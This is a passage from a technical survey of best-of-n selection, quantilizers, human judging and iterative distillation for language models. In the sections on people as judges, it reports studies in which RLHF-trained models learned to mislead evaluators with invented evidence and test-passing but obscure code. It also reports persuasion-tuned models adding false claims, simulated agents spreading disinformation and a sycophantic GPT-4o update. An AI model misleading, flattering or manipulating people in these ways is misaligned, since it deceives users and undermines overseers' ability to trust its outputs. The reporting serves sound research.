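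The results depended on the judge. When OASST judged Phi-3-Mini's answers to GSM8K, pessimism raised accuracy by 0.9% over a single answer, whereas best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the stronger ArmoRM, best-of-n gained slightly more than pessimism on GSM8K (13.1% against 12.4%) but less on MATH (21.7% against 26.7%). Many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured pessimism, because the researchers used the best $\beta$ they found but kept n fixed at 8,192. Sriraman and Block point out that best-of-n with a well-chosen n mostly did better in these experiments or needed fewer samples.

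### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a simpler limit in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). If an agent's goal is slightly wrong and it always takes the highest-scoring action, it may find an extreme action that its designers never considered. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as the things a person might do, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, keeping their relative probabilities.

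Suppose the tenant draws n drafts, keeps the k with the highest scores and sends one of those at random. A letter with base probability $p$ appears $np$ times on average among the n drafts, and each copy has at most a $1/k$ chance of being sent. The probability that she sends that letter is therefore at most

$$\frac{np}{k}.$$

Best-of-n keeps only one draft, so $k=1$ and the limit is $np$: any output can become up to n times as likely. A quantilizer keeps $k=qn$ drafts, so the limit is $p/q$, however large n is. With $q=10\%$, no letter becomes more than ten times as likely. The same limit applies to expected harm. If $c(y)\ge 0$ is the harm done by output $y$, then

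$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c(y)]\le\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(y)].$$

This holds for every measure of harm, including ones nobody has thought of, and requires nothing of the judge.

Best-of-10 and a quantilizer with $q=10\%$ both have a limit of ten, but the quantilizer can achieve a higher win rate. With an accurate judge, best-of-10 beats a fresh draft 90.9% of the time. A random draft from the top tenth wins 95% of the time, because drafts in the top tenth beat between 90% and 100% of all drafts. The quantilizer again needs a larger pool to gain this advantage. With ten drafts, the top tenth is a single draft and the two rules are identical, while with 100 drafts the quantilizer's win rate is 94.6%.

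In the example where one draft in 1,000 cites an invented statute, the tenant could draw 1,000 drafts and send one at random from the 25 the judge rates highest. She would send the invented statute 4% of the time, compared with 63% if she sent the top-rated draft. Average quality would be just under 70 points instead of 41, and slightly above 68.8, the highest average she could get from best-of-n with any number of drafts.

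Sriraman and Block arrive at the same rule by a different route. They look for a distribution with high proxy scores and penalise it wherever an output's probability exceeds $M$ times its base probability. The solution is to sample from the top $1/M$ of outputs, which is a quantilizer with $q=1/M$. Ignoring constants, they prove that its win rate falls short of that of a better generator $\pi^*$ by at most

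$$M\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}+\mathcal E_M(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac1n.$$

The corresponding bound for best-of-n contains $n\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, which grows with the pool. In this bound, the judge's error is multiplied by $M$ instead of $n$, so a larger $n$ only improves the bound.

Sriraman and Block also argue that Huang and colleagues' pessimism can be a poor choice when the aim is to win comparisons. For any factor, they construct a case in which pessimism's shortfall in win rate, relative to the better generator, is that many times the shortfall from sampling from the top fraction, with $\beta$ and $M$ each set to their best values. Pessimism's weights depend on the size of the scores, while a win rate depends only on which output is better. The proof doesn't establish how common such cases are. Since $M$ still has to be tuned, they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the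 usual choice where a decline at large n isn't a concern.

A quantilizer's protection depends on its base distribution. If the invented statute leads to a countersuit and such a letter is worth −500 points, these letters lower average quality by about 0.56 points when the tenant sends drafts unread. Choosing from the top 2.5% multiplies that loss by 40, to about 22 points. Average quality then falls to about 49, below the 59 she would get by sending a draft unread. The limit does not help if the generator often cheats. If one attempt in ten is a successful cheat, the top tenth may consist entirely of cheats.

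A larger $q$ is safer but improves the output less. The limit also compounds over a series of choices. With $q=50\%$, selection can make each step at most twice as likely, but it can make a particular sequence of ten steps up to 1,024 times as likely.

### Voting among the winners

When outputs end in a definite answer, such as a number, the system can compare answers instead of single outputs. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Majority of the Bests* that best-of-n with an imperfect judge is unreliable from one run to the next. For about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of returning the right answer. If best-of-n returns the right answer more often than any other, choosing the answer it returns most often across many runs is more reliable than using a single run.

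Many separate runs would be expensive, so the method reuses one pool:

1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and note the final answer of the one with the top score.
3. Repeat the second step about 10,000 times.
4. Return the answer that won most often.

The repetitions use no new outputs or scores, so they add almost no computation. The number m must be much smaller than n. If the two were equal, the top-scoring candidate would be drawn at least once in about 63% of the repetitions and win each time, so the result would always match best-of-n. The researchers use m close to $\sqrt n$, or choose it automatically by finding a value where small changes in m barely affect the distribution of winners. With n = 128 and m = 11, the top candidate wins only 8% of the repetitions, so one badly overrated output can't decide the result alone.

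Rakhsha and colleagues tested their method on all 30 combinations of five question sets, three generators and two reward models. It improved on best-of-n in 25 of them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for one generator, Qwen2.5-3B, with the reward model GRM and n = 128.

| Questions | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 70.0 |
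| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 66.1 | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 49.0 | 52.5 | 56.5 |
| GSM8K | 81.0 | 80.4 | 82.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.7 | 76.2 | 77.4 |

In some other combinations, most of the improvement over best-of-n came from voting alone. With Llama-3.1-8B and ArmoRM on MATH-500, the new method scored 11.4 points above best-of-n but only 2.3 above a plain majority vote. The new method did no better than an older one that adds up the reward model's scores for each answer.

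When a wrong answer is the most common winner, the method returns it almost every time, while best-of-n would sometimes be right by luck.

### Small batches and the option to reject

All these rules return something even if every candidate is bad. An ordinary reward model can't prevent this, because it learns only which of two outputs people prefer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, collect different training data. They let people choose one of the candidates or reject them all. If $R_i$ is the reward model's score for candidate $i$, the model assumes that a person chooses that candidate with probability

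$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{1+\sum_j e^{R_j}},$$

where the 1 represents the option to reject everything. A score of zero then has a definite meaning: the person would be as likely to choose the candidate as to reject it. The standard can differ between requests, since people may tolerate small errors in a poem that they would not accept in a factual answer.

The system splits its budget into small batches. After each batch, it stops if the best candidate scores above a threshold and otherwise draws another batch. If no batch produces an acceptable candidate, the system can decline to answer or pass the request to a person. Raising the threshold makes the system more cautious but slower.

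Rho and Lee tested this on a task built from film reviews. With ordinary best-of-n, false acceptances (approvals of candidates that aren't good enough) more than doubled between n = 1 and n = 32. The cautious setting cut them by 70% compared with best-of-n, and the fast setting made the system over 22% faster on average. These gains come from different thresholds, so a user can't expect both at once.

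On a hard request, drawing candidates in small batches doesn't reduce the risk of accepting a bad one. If every candidate is bad and the judge wrongly passes 1% of them, the chance of accepting one is 27.5% whether the system draws 32 candidates together or in four batches of eight. Only a stricter threshold or fewer candidates in total would lower that risk. Batches help more on easy requests, where the system usually stops after the first few candidates, so the judge has fewer chances to pick one it overrates.

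## People as judges

People can rank drafts for almost any request, even when there is no test or suitable reward model for it. But they read slowly, often disagree, and usually have to choose before anyone has tried the output.

### How well people choose

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a human judge with an automated one on the same candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote 4,000 research ideas on each of seven topics in language technology, but only about 200 per topic were distinct. The same model then ranked the distinct ideas in a tournament of pairwise comparisons. Separately, Si, the first author, picked the best of the model's ideas by hand. Without knowing where the ideas came from, 79 researchers then scored 49 from each selection and 49 from human experts on a scale of 1 to 10.

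| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 | 4.68 |
| Written and chosen by the model | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 | 4.85 |
| Written by the model, chosen by Si | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 | 5.34 |

Si and the model each picked 49 ideas, but only 17 were the same. The other 32 in each selection account for the whole half-point gap in the overall score, so Si's 32 averaged about 0.75 points higher than the model's. This is a sizeable advantage for the human judge, but it rests on one person's choices, and the study tested each selection against the experts' ideas but didn't test the two selections against each other.

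The reviewers often disagreed. To measure this, the researchers repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 71.9% for papers submitted to a machine learning conference, which reviewers could judge by the papers' experimental results. The best automated judge agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

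In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then tested whether the ideas were as good as they looked. They randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers scored the finished projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| Score | Model's ideas, before → after | Experts' ideas, before → after |
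|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

The model's ideas lost their lead on all four measures. The experts' higher final scores could be due to chance, since the comparison has only 43 ideas, but the model's scores fell more than the experts' did, and that difference was statistically significant on every measure.

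Reviewers of the written proposals had often assumed that the experiments would work. In the first study, their overall scores had almost no correlation with their feasibility scores (0.10) but correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85). One of the model's proposals excited reviewers partly because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who ran it replaced the speakers with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Planned human evaluations were dropped in this way from six of the model's ideas, but excluding those ideas from the analysis did not change the conclusions.

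Selection may also have contributed to the fall. The model's ideas came from the top of a large pool, while each expert submitted one idea. If the features that impress the selector on paper also impress the reviewers, choosing from a large pool raises the reviewers' first scores, which then fall when someone runs the experiments. This is the winner's curse. The study's design doesn't separate this effect from other explanations, such as the model's weaker sense of what is practical.

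Psychologists have found similar problems when people choose among their own ideas. *The selection of creative ideas after individual idea generation* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2010) found that people tended to pick feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. People told to choose creative ideas picked more original ones but were less satisfied with their choices. But *Discernment and Creativity* (Silvia, 2008) found that people's choices of their own most creative responses agreed with independent judges more often than chance would predict.

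The stage at which people choose also matters. In *When Silver Is Gold* (Berg, 2019), people ranked their rough ideas before developing them, and they tended to rank the idea with the most potential second. Berg suggests that people favour ideas that are already concrete, although a more abstract idea may have more room to improve. A tenant choosing a draft letter to edit might likewise pick the most polished one, even if another would be better to build on.

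### How many readers a verdict needs

Which output gets chosen depends partly on who is judging. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to choose the best of four short texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of choices about how positive a text was and 46% of choices about summaries.

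In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a Google Research post, Korn and Welty (2026) ask how many people should rate each item when researchers compare two AI models. They summarise *Forest vs Tree*, a study by Pandita, Korn and colleagues that used real ratings of offensive comments, chatbot safety and job-related posts to simulate evaluations of different sizes. The simulated models always differed, so a design was good if it reliably detected the difference. The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often needed more than ten.

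Researchers who want to know how often a model matches the majority opinion should usually spend their budget on more items. Those who want to capture the range of opinion need more raters per item, because the majority verdict is the same whether 51% or 95% of people find a comment offensive. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating twice as many documents once each gave a more stable ranking of systems than rating each document twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2026) reports that even five to ten responses per item are too few for many common measures. The number needed can rise further when researchers account for each rater's habits. A harsh rater is harsh on every item, so her errors do not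 cancel out as she rates more. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for such habits raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on a set of chatbot conversations.

These studies compare whole systems over many items. The tenant has a single request, and she wants to know whether to ask friends to reread the drafts she has or to read some new ones. Suppose true quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and each reader makes an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $k$ people read every draft and she sends the one with the highest average score, its expected true quality is

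$$\frac{e_n}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/k}},$$

where $e_n$ is the expected best of n draws. With 100 readings to spend in total, the results are as follows.

| Drafts | Readers per draft | True quality, σ = 1 | True quality, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 50 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.30 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.47 | 1.30 |

When readers are fairly accurate, the balance between the number of drafts and the number of readers per draft hardly matters, as long as there are at least 25 drafts. When readers' errors are twice as large as the real differences in quality, 25 drafts with four readers each give better results than 100 drafts with one reader each. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the readers share, such as believing that the invented statute is real.

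### What choosing costs

One person reads the candidates one after another, so reading time grows in proportion to n, while each additional candidate improves the expected result by less. If the tenant's drafts vary with a standard deviation of 5 points and she judges them perfectly, the fifth draft adds 0.67 points on average and the twenty-first adds 0.11.

The time judging takes also depends on the kind of output. Someone can compare four pictures in a few seconds, but comparing four contracts may take all afternoon. The judge has to understand the request only once, however many candidates there are, which is partly why Ziegler and colleagues gave their labellers four texts at a time. This saves relatively little time when the candidates themselves are long. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' first study spent an average of 32 minutes on each idea. At that pace, one person would need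 about 740 hours to review the roughly 1,400 distinct ideas that the model produced, so anyone choosing from such a pool has to skim.

Software companies already have more machine-written code than their staff can read carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone adds them to a program. By April 2026 the average active developer was writing 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

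People reviewed 89% of pull requests before the change and 68% after it. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while people continued to approve about half without commenting. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and handled the extra load mostly by approving more without comment. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

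Lighter human review didn't cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures miss unnoticed faults and code that works but will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit its developers' use of the tools, so output may not increase as much elsewhere.

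*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes how heavier review loads can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. It also describes a dispute over whether people should review code at all. StrongDM, a software company, tells its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others insist that a person must remain accountable for what goes into a product.

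In these companies, reviewers mostly saw one version of each change, but some coding tools now produce several. Since June 2025, OpenAI's Codex has been able to generate several solutions to a task for the user to compare. Cursor, a code editor, introduced a similar feature that October, with up to eight agents working on one request in separate copies of the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median change had 61 lines by April 2026. Eight versions of that length would total nearly 500 lines, of which the developer would keep only 61. Running the versions can be quicker than reading them, especially for a web page whose appearance matters, but hidden faults still take time to find. In December 2025, Cursor added an automated judge that compares the attempts and recommends one. This saves reading time, but a user who accepts the recommendation without checking it is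 no longer judging the code.

### When people approve of the wrong outputs

A hurried judge looks for signs of quality that are quick to check, and a generator trained on that judge's choices may learn to produce those signs. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in one of the first attempts to train a large language model on human choices. They trained a reward model on 60,000 choices they had collected among summaries, then used it to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by reinforcement learning.

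The resulting models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers nevertheless preferred the models' summaries to ones written by people in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the models' summaries.

The summaries that copied were more often accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. For the model that copied, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries were accurate. A model that had learned from human-written summaries paraphrased more, but only 8 and 19 of its summaries were accurate. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but hadn't mentioned copying. They suspect that some labellers looked mainly for copied sentences, which are easy to spot and usually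 true. If so, these labellers rewarded copying rather than the good writing the researchers wanted.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a more serious problem. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Ziegler and colleagues had, to train two small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, with the model's argument in front of them, or ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They earned more for correct decisions.

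| Task and source of the training score | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

Evaluators approved outputs more often, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. With the reward model made for the task, evaluators were wrong on 58.5% of questions, which is worse than random guessing. The trained question-answering model invented or selectively quoted evidence and gave consistent arguments for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to try.

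Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, but the researchers chose the programming score to resemble how their evaluators worked, after a pilot study showed that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The time limits were also strict, and the evaluators were wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions even before the models' training. A judge with more time or good tests might have caught many of the errors.

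Best-of-n can also influence people, even when nobody retrains the generator. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on over 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn of a new conversation, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Before and after the conversation, British participants reported how much they agreed with political statements.

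On two open models from Meta, choosing replies this way increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, went from an effect of about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 highly persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect. For the leading commercial models, selection added only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may have been too similar to leave the reward model much to choose from.

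Selection also led the open models to make about one more factual claim per conversation, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive. The reward model scored only the expected change in opinion, so a false claim could score as highly as a true one. Across the study, which checked more than 466,000 claims, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

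In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found the same trade-off when they trained small models to win over audiences played by another language model. In a simulated market, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% larger vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on simulated social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. These are all relative increases. Hackenburg and colleagues' study is better evidence of how people respond, because the audiences in *Moloch's Bargain* were simulated.

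A similar problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This and other changes had probably weakened the signal that previously limited flattery.

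Human judges also influenced the decision to release the update. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A user who enjoys agreement may sincerely rate each reply highly and still be worse off after a week of bad advice.

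A company can also apply best-of-n to its models, using public votes to help choose which one to publish. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, visitors enter a request, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions there and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025.

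Even if all 27 versions were equally good, and random error in each rating had a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. This effect is called the winner's curse. When the researchers entered two identical copies of a model as a test, the copies' ratings differed by 17 points. The site's operators disputed parts of the study, including its estimates of how much private testing helps.

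Meta's result had another problem besides chance. The company had announced a high ranking for an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had adapted for conversation. Visitors' votes placed that version second, but it was chattier than the one Meta released for download, which came 32nd when the site tested it.

### What a person can add

A human choice is most informative when the person's own preference is the standard. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue stories in a positive tone, using only about 5,000 human choices. For comparison, they trained another version with an automated judge that had learned to recognise positive product reviews, which are not quite like positive stories. People preferred the version trained on human choices in 77% of comparisons.

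People may also know things that the request left out. The tenant might remember that her landlord responds badly to threats, or that she still needs a reference from him. An automated judge could have used these facts too if she had included them in the request, but she may not have realised they mattered until she read a draft threatening to sue.

Experts seem to notice originality in research ideas and papers more than automated judges do. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews written by language models focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. When people judge whether a remark is offensive, their disagreement is informative, and a single automated score would hide it.

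A human judge adds much less when a test or proof checker can verify the output. People also judge long, technical outputs poorly when they have only a few minutes and no information that the machine lacks, as Wen and colleagues found.

Many tasks include both kinds of question, so an automated judge could reject some candidates before a person chooses from the rest. The automated step has to be lenient. If Si had seen only the 49 ideas the model ranked highest, 32 of the ideas Si chose would have been missing. The tenant would be safer having software remove only the letters that cite nonexistent statutes, then judging the tone of the others herself.

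## Training the generator on the outputs that were chosen

The selection rules described so far leave the generator unchanged. Distillation instead trains it to write winning outputs on the first attempt, and a company can repeat the process with each improved generator:

1. Draw n candidates for each of many requests.
2. Have the judge choose the best candidate for each request.
3. Train the generator to imitate the winners.
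4. Return to the first step with the new generator.

### How gains and errors compound

Suppose that the judge is accurate and that training reproduces best-of-n perfectly. If an output's rank is again the fraction of the original generator's outputs that it beats, the best of n candidates has a rank below $t$ with probability $t^n$. After one round of training, that is also the probability for a single output from the new generator. The best of n outputs from the new generator therefore has a rank below $t$ with probability

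$$(t^n)^n=t^{n^2}.$$

After $k$ rounds the exponent is $n^k$, so $k$ rounds of best-of-n are equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^k$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this equivalence.

The table applies it to two cases with n = 10. In the first, one output in 100 is good and the judge always recognises it. In the second, one letter in 1,000 cites the invented statute and the tenant always ranks it first. The last column gives the average quality of the letters in the second case, using the same scores as before.

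| Rounds | Equivalent n | Good output, accurate judge | Invented statute, fooled judge | Average quality of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 60.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 67.2 |
| 2 | 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 67.5 |
| 3 | 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63.2% | 40.7 |
| 4 | 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 20.0 |

Three rounds use 30 candidates per request instead of 1,000, and afterwards the generator needs only one attempt. But the loop magnifies the judge's errors at the same rate. One round of best-of-n can make an output at most $n$ times as likely, while $k$ rounds can make it up to $n^k$ times as likely. A company that measured the quality of these letters after every round would see a large improvement, then almost none, then a collapse. Drawing fewer candidates next time wouldn't fix the problem, because the generator itself would now write the invented statute, so the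 company would have to go back to an earlier version.

Perfect imitation is a strong assumption. When one output in 100 is good and n is 10, about 90% of requests have no good candidate in the first round, so the generator mostly learns to imitate the least bad output. It also has to answer requests that were not in its training data, so progress depends on how well what it learns from one request carries over to others, which the arithmetic leaves out.

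### From board games to language models

The loop worked in board games before anyone applied it to large language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They took the idea from psychological theories that separate fast intuition from slow reasoning. A neural network called the apprentice suggests a move immediately, while a slower program called the expert searches through possible continuations, using the apprentice's suggestions to guide the search. The apprentice then learns to imitate the expert's choices, which improves its suggestions and therefore the next search.

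They tested this on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. The first expert had no neural network and simulated 10,000 continuations per move. After training on its choices, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against it without searching. When the apprentice guided the search, the combination won 97% of games against the original expert. Using the network halved the search speed, but giving the original expert twice as many simulations instead raised its win rate to only 56%.

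The apprentice played better when it was trained on how often the expert's search had explored each move than when it was trained only on the move the expert chose. The exploration counts let it distinguish a narrow preference from a clear one, although both versions predicted the expert's choices about equally well.

According to Anthony and colleagues, progress in each round depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice and how much of that difference the new apprentice learns. In Hex, both stayed large enough for later apprentices to beat earlier experts. The final system won 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 simulations per move, and it was still improving when training stopped.

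DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from the rules alone and surpassed the company's earlier Go programs. Its training used about 100,000 times as much computation as Anthony and colleagues' system. It also adopted a new expert only if it defeated the current one, a check that Anthony and colleagues found unnecessary. This check is easy in a game, where the rules determine who has won, but a company training a model to write letters has no equally reliable way to confirm that a new version is better.

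STaR, a method that Eric Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022, applied a similar loop to reasoning in language models. The model writes out its reasoning for each question, and training uses only the attempts that reach the right answer. When the model fails, it is given the right answer and prompted to write reasoning that leads to it. On a set of common-sense questions, the trained model performed about as well as one 30 times its size that had been trained to answer directly. Because attempts are selected only by their final answer, the loop can also reinforce faulty reasoning that happens to end correctly.

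OpenAI used a version of this method with human judges for its text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 models. It trained them on answers written by people and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. Unlike best-of-n, which keeps the best candidate even if all are poor, this method uses a fixed standard. Many outsiders assumed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, as it had in a well-known paper on following instructions, until *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* used OpenAI's documentation to correct the mistake.

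Meta used best-of-n in training its Llama chat models, under the name rejection sampling. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions. Up to the fourth, Meta fine-tuned the model only on the candidates that a reward model ranked highest. After that, it followed this fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated candidates, and the smaller models were trained on the selected ones. The smaller models could therefore learn from answers they would rarely or never have written themselves. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta typically generated 10 to 30 candidates per request, usually with the best model from the previous round.

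### Training towards the best-of-n distribution

Imitating the winners is a sound method in principle. With unlimited data, the generator that best predicts them is the one that reproduces best-of-n exactly. But Gui and colleagues found that it improved their model only marginally, partly because it discards the other n − 1 candidates. Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst candidate for each request. If $\pi$ is the generator in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original one, part of the training minimises the average of

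$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi(y_{\text{worst}})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}})}-g_n\right)^2,\qquad g_n=(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac1k.$$

The first two terms measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much training has raised the winner's probability relative to the loser's. The constant $g_n$ is the average rise under true best-of-n. For n = 8 it is about 18, which corresponds to the ratio of the two probabilities growing by a factor of about 76 million. The rise under true best-of-n varies from pair to pair, so a generator that hit the average on every pair would still not match true best-of-n exactly.

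This formula controls only the ratio between the winner's and loser's probabilities. A generator can satisfy it by making both outputs less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. The lost probability then goes to other outputs, which in practice were often very long. BoNBoN prevents this by also training the generator to imitate the winner in the ordinary way.

In tests on conversations, Pythia-2.8B, a small research model, won about 85% of comparisons with its original version after BoNBoN training with n = 8. That is close to the 89% expected from drawing eight candidates and selecting the best each time. Other training methods could match that win rate, but some nearly doubled the average length of the responses. A reward model decided which response was better, so the experiment shows how closely training reproduced that judge's selections but gives little evidence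 of what people would have preferred.

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, train the generator by reinforcement learning instead. They minimise the KL divergence of the generator from the best-of-n distribution. Leaving ties aside, this is the same as maximising

$$(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\ln u(y)]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $u(y)$ is the output's rank by the judge's score. The first term rewards high ranks and the second penalises drift from the original generator. Because n appears only as a weight, the company can raise it without drawing more candidates. It does need to estimate the ranks beforehand, by scoring a sample of the original generator's outputs. About 200 per request were enough for stable estimates in a task that involved continuing film reviews.

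The logarithm penalizes poor outputs heavily. An output that falls from the middle of the ranking to the bottom 1% loses 3.9 points, while one that rises from the middle to the very top gains 0.7. The reward depends only on the order of the judge's scores, not their size. Sessa and colleagues, who derive the same objective, conjecture that these two features make reward hacking less likely. But the features don't protect against the invented statute, because a letter that the judge ranks first gets the highest reward whatever its true quality.

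The direction of the KL divergence also affects what the generator learns. Ordinary imitation penalises the generator for giving too little probability to outputs that best-of-n might return, so the generator tends to spread its outputs too widely. The variational method penalises it for producing outputs that best-of-n would rarely return, which it can avoid by concentrating on a few safe outputs. BOND combines the two penalties, usually in equal parts. In an experiment on summaries with n = 8, the combination brought the generator close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures, while each penalty alone did well mainly on its own measure.

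In Amini and colleagues' test on film reviews, their method produced half of the best trade-offs between win rate and KL divergence among trained models, while BoNBoN produced only 4%. On summaries with n = 100, their method again came closest to actual best-of-n, which still scored highest. Amini's group and the BoNBoN group each found their own method the most successful, and both used small models and reward models as judges, so the methods' ranking is uncertain. Training a model simply to imitate the chosen outputs did poorly in both groups' experiments.

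### Gains over several rounds

Sessa and colleagues tested whether repeating a small selection works as well in practice as in theory. In each round, the generator learns to match the best of two outputs from a slightly older version of itself. The older version improves along with the generator, so if imitation were perfect, ten rounds would be equivalent to best-of-1,024.

In the experiment on summaries, training towards a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 soon stopped raising the reward model's score. The iterative version, which takes small repeated steps, kept raising it and reached about the same score as the fixed versions at a given KL divergence. Google used a version of this method to train released models, including Gemma 1.1.

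These results show that the loop can keep raising the proxy score. In the example of the tenant's letters, the score would also have kept rising, even in the round when quality collapsed, so judging true quality requires a measure that the training didn't use.

*Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a commercial ByteDance model that interprets images and text. After each round of reinforcement learning, the company gave the latest model new, difficult problems and kept the answers that automatic checkers marked correct. It removed answers with endless repetition or excessive reasoning and used the rest to train the starting point for the next round. ByteDance reports consistent improvement over four rounds. Since every round also included new problems and more reinforcement learning, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from imitating the chosen answers. The same is true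 of Llama 2, whose training method changed between versions.

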